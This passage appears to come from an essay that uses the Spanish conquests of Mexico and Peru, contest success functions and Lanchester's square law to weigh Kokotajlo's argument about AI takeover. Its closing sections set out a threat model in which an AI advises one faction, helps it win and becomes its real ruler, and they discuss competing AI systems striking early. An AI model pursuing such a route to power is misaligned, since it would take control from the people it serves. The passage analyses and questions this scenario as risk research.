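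Kokotajlo replies that the Americas had no other empires as large as the Aztecs' and the Incas', so the Spaniards succeeded in both relevant cases. His reply has some merit, because Florida had no emperor to kidnap and no large tribute system to take over. But two cases cannot show that success was likely. If each attempt had only a one-in-three chance, both would still succeed one time in nine. Cortés also came close to losing everything at least twice, first against Tlaxcala and then while escaping from Tenochtitlan.

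### How a resource share translates into a chance of winning

Economists describe such conflicts with a contest success function, which turns the resources each side commits into a chance of winning. Gordon Tullock used the standard form in a 1980 article on lobbying, and Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, discussed how well it fits war. If the two sides commit resources $x$ and $y$, the first side wins with probability

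$$p=\frac{x^m}{x^m+y^m}.$$

The exponent $m$ determines how much the larger side benefits from its size. If $m$ is 1, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the resources. If $m$ is higher, the larger side's chance is greater than its share, a case that *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025) calls "rich-rewarding". As $m$ approaches infinity, the larger side's chance of winning approaches 1.

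A side with 10% of the resources has a 10% chance of winning if $m$ is 1. If $m$ is 2, its chance is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.81), or about 1.2%. If its resources are ten times as effective, its 10 units count as 100 against the other side's 90, which makes it the slight favourite.

Hwang (2009), in *Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation*, estimated the exponent as 0.70 from 315 battles in 17th-century Europe and 3.42 from 188 battles in the Second World War. The two estimates are not fully comparable because the first uses numbers of soldiers and the second uses ratings of combat power.

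| Side with 10% of the resources | $m$ = 0.70 | $m$ = 1 | $m$ = 2 | $m$ = 3.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally effective | 18% | 10% | 1.2% | 0.05% |
| Ten times as effective | 52% | 53% | 55% | 59% |

A resource share is therefore a poor measure of power unless both sides' resources are about equally effective. A side whose resources are $e$ times as effective as its opponent's has an even chance of winning when its share is $1/(1+e)$, whatever the exponent. That share is 50% if the resources are equally effective, about 9% if the side's are ten times as effective, and 1% if they are 99 times as effective.

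The result also depends on what "ten times as effective" means. Jia and Skaperdas describe a version in which the advantage multiplies $x^m$ instead of $x$. If $m$ is 2, a tenfold advantage of this kind gives the smaller side only an 11% chance of winning. This version might apply when combat follows Frederick Lanchester's square law, a model from the First World War in which each side's losses are proportional to the number of enemies firing at it. A soldier who kills ten times as fast is then worth only about three ordinary soldiers, because the enemy has to kill only one person to stop him.

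Under this law, whether an enemy is divided can matter as much as its size. For example, 100 soldiers who kill ten times as fast as ordinary soldiers would lose to 900 ordinary soldiers who attacked all at once. If the 900 came in nine separate groups of 100, the smaller force would defeat every group and have about 32 soldiers left.

The formula leaves out the politics of the Spanish conquests. The Spaniards were 0.4% of the soldiers in Mexico, but they belonged to a coalition that had 80% of them. With $m$ equal to 1, the formula gives the Spaniards a 0.4% chance of winning if they are counted alone and the coalition an 80% chance. At Cajamarca, most of Atahualpa's 80,000 soldiers never fought, so the ratio of 476 to one does not describe the resources each side used.

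Even when both sides' resources are equally effective, knowing each side's share may not be enough to determine its odds of winning. Hirshleifer proposed a formula based on the difference between the two sides' resources rather than their ratio. With one of his example settings, a side with 10 units against 90 has a 3.9% chance of winning, but a side with 20 against 180 has only a 0.2% chance. If he is right, doubling everyone's resources lowers the weaker side's chance of winning, even though its share stays the same. The open-to-all argument depends on this not happening. Hwang tentatively found that the ratio formula fitted the 17th-century battles better.

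### What the conquests imply about AI

Kokotajlo argues that an AI would not need godlike technology, or more power than the rest of the world combined, to take over. He suggests that it might advise one group in a conflict, help that group win and gradually become the real ruler. The evidence about Tlaxcala supports the first part of this story, because a party with very few soldiers of its own can matter a great deal if it offers something that a much larger ally lacks. It is harder to explain how the adviser becomes the ruler. In Mexico, the Spanish had a growing supply of people from overseas, and an AI would need some equivalent, such as more computers to run copies of itself.

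In *Niko Movich's Quick takes*, Movich objects to a similar analogy by the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, arguing that a contest of strength is the wrong model for the danger because the greatest harm of colonial conquest came from disease, which neither side understood. *Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors* defends the analogy but lists assumptions that could fail, including that several AI systems compete and that some expect to become weaker relative to the others. It adds that people might defeat the first AI to attack, because competition could make it strike too early, just as the Aztecs might have defeated Cortés.

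The analogy also depends on how many parties can offer the same help. Tlaxcala could not choose among several groups of Spaniards when it decided to spare Cortés. If many people had AI systems of similar ability, a group looking for an advantage could turn to another system, and no single system would have as much bargaining power as Cortés did. People deciding whether to trust such an ally would also know how Spain later treated its allies.
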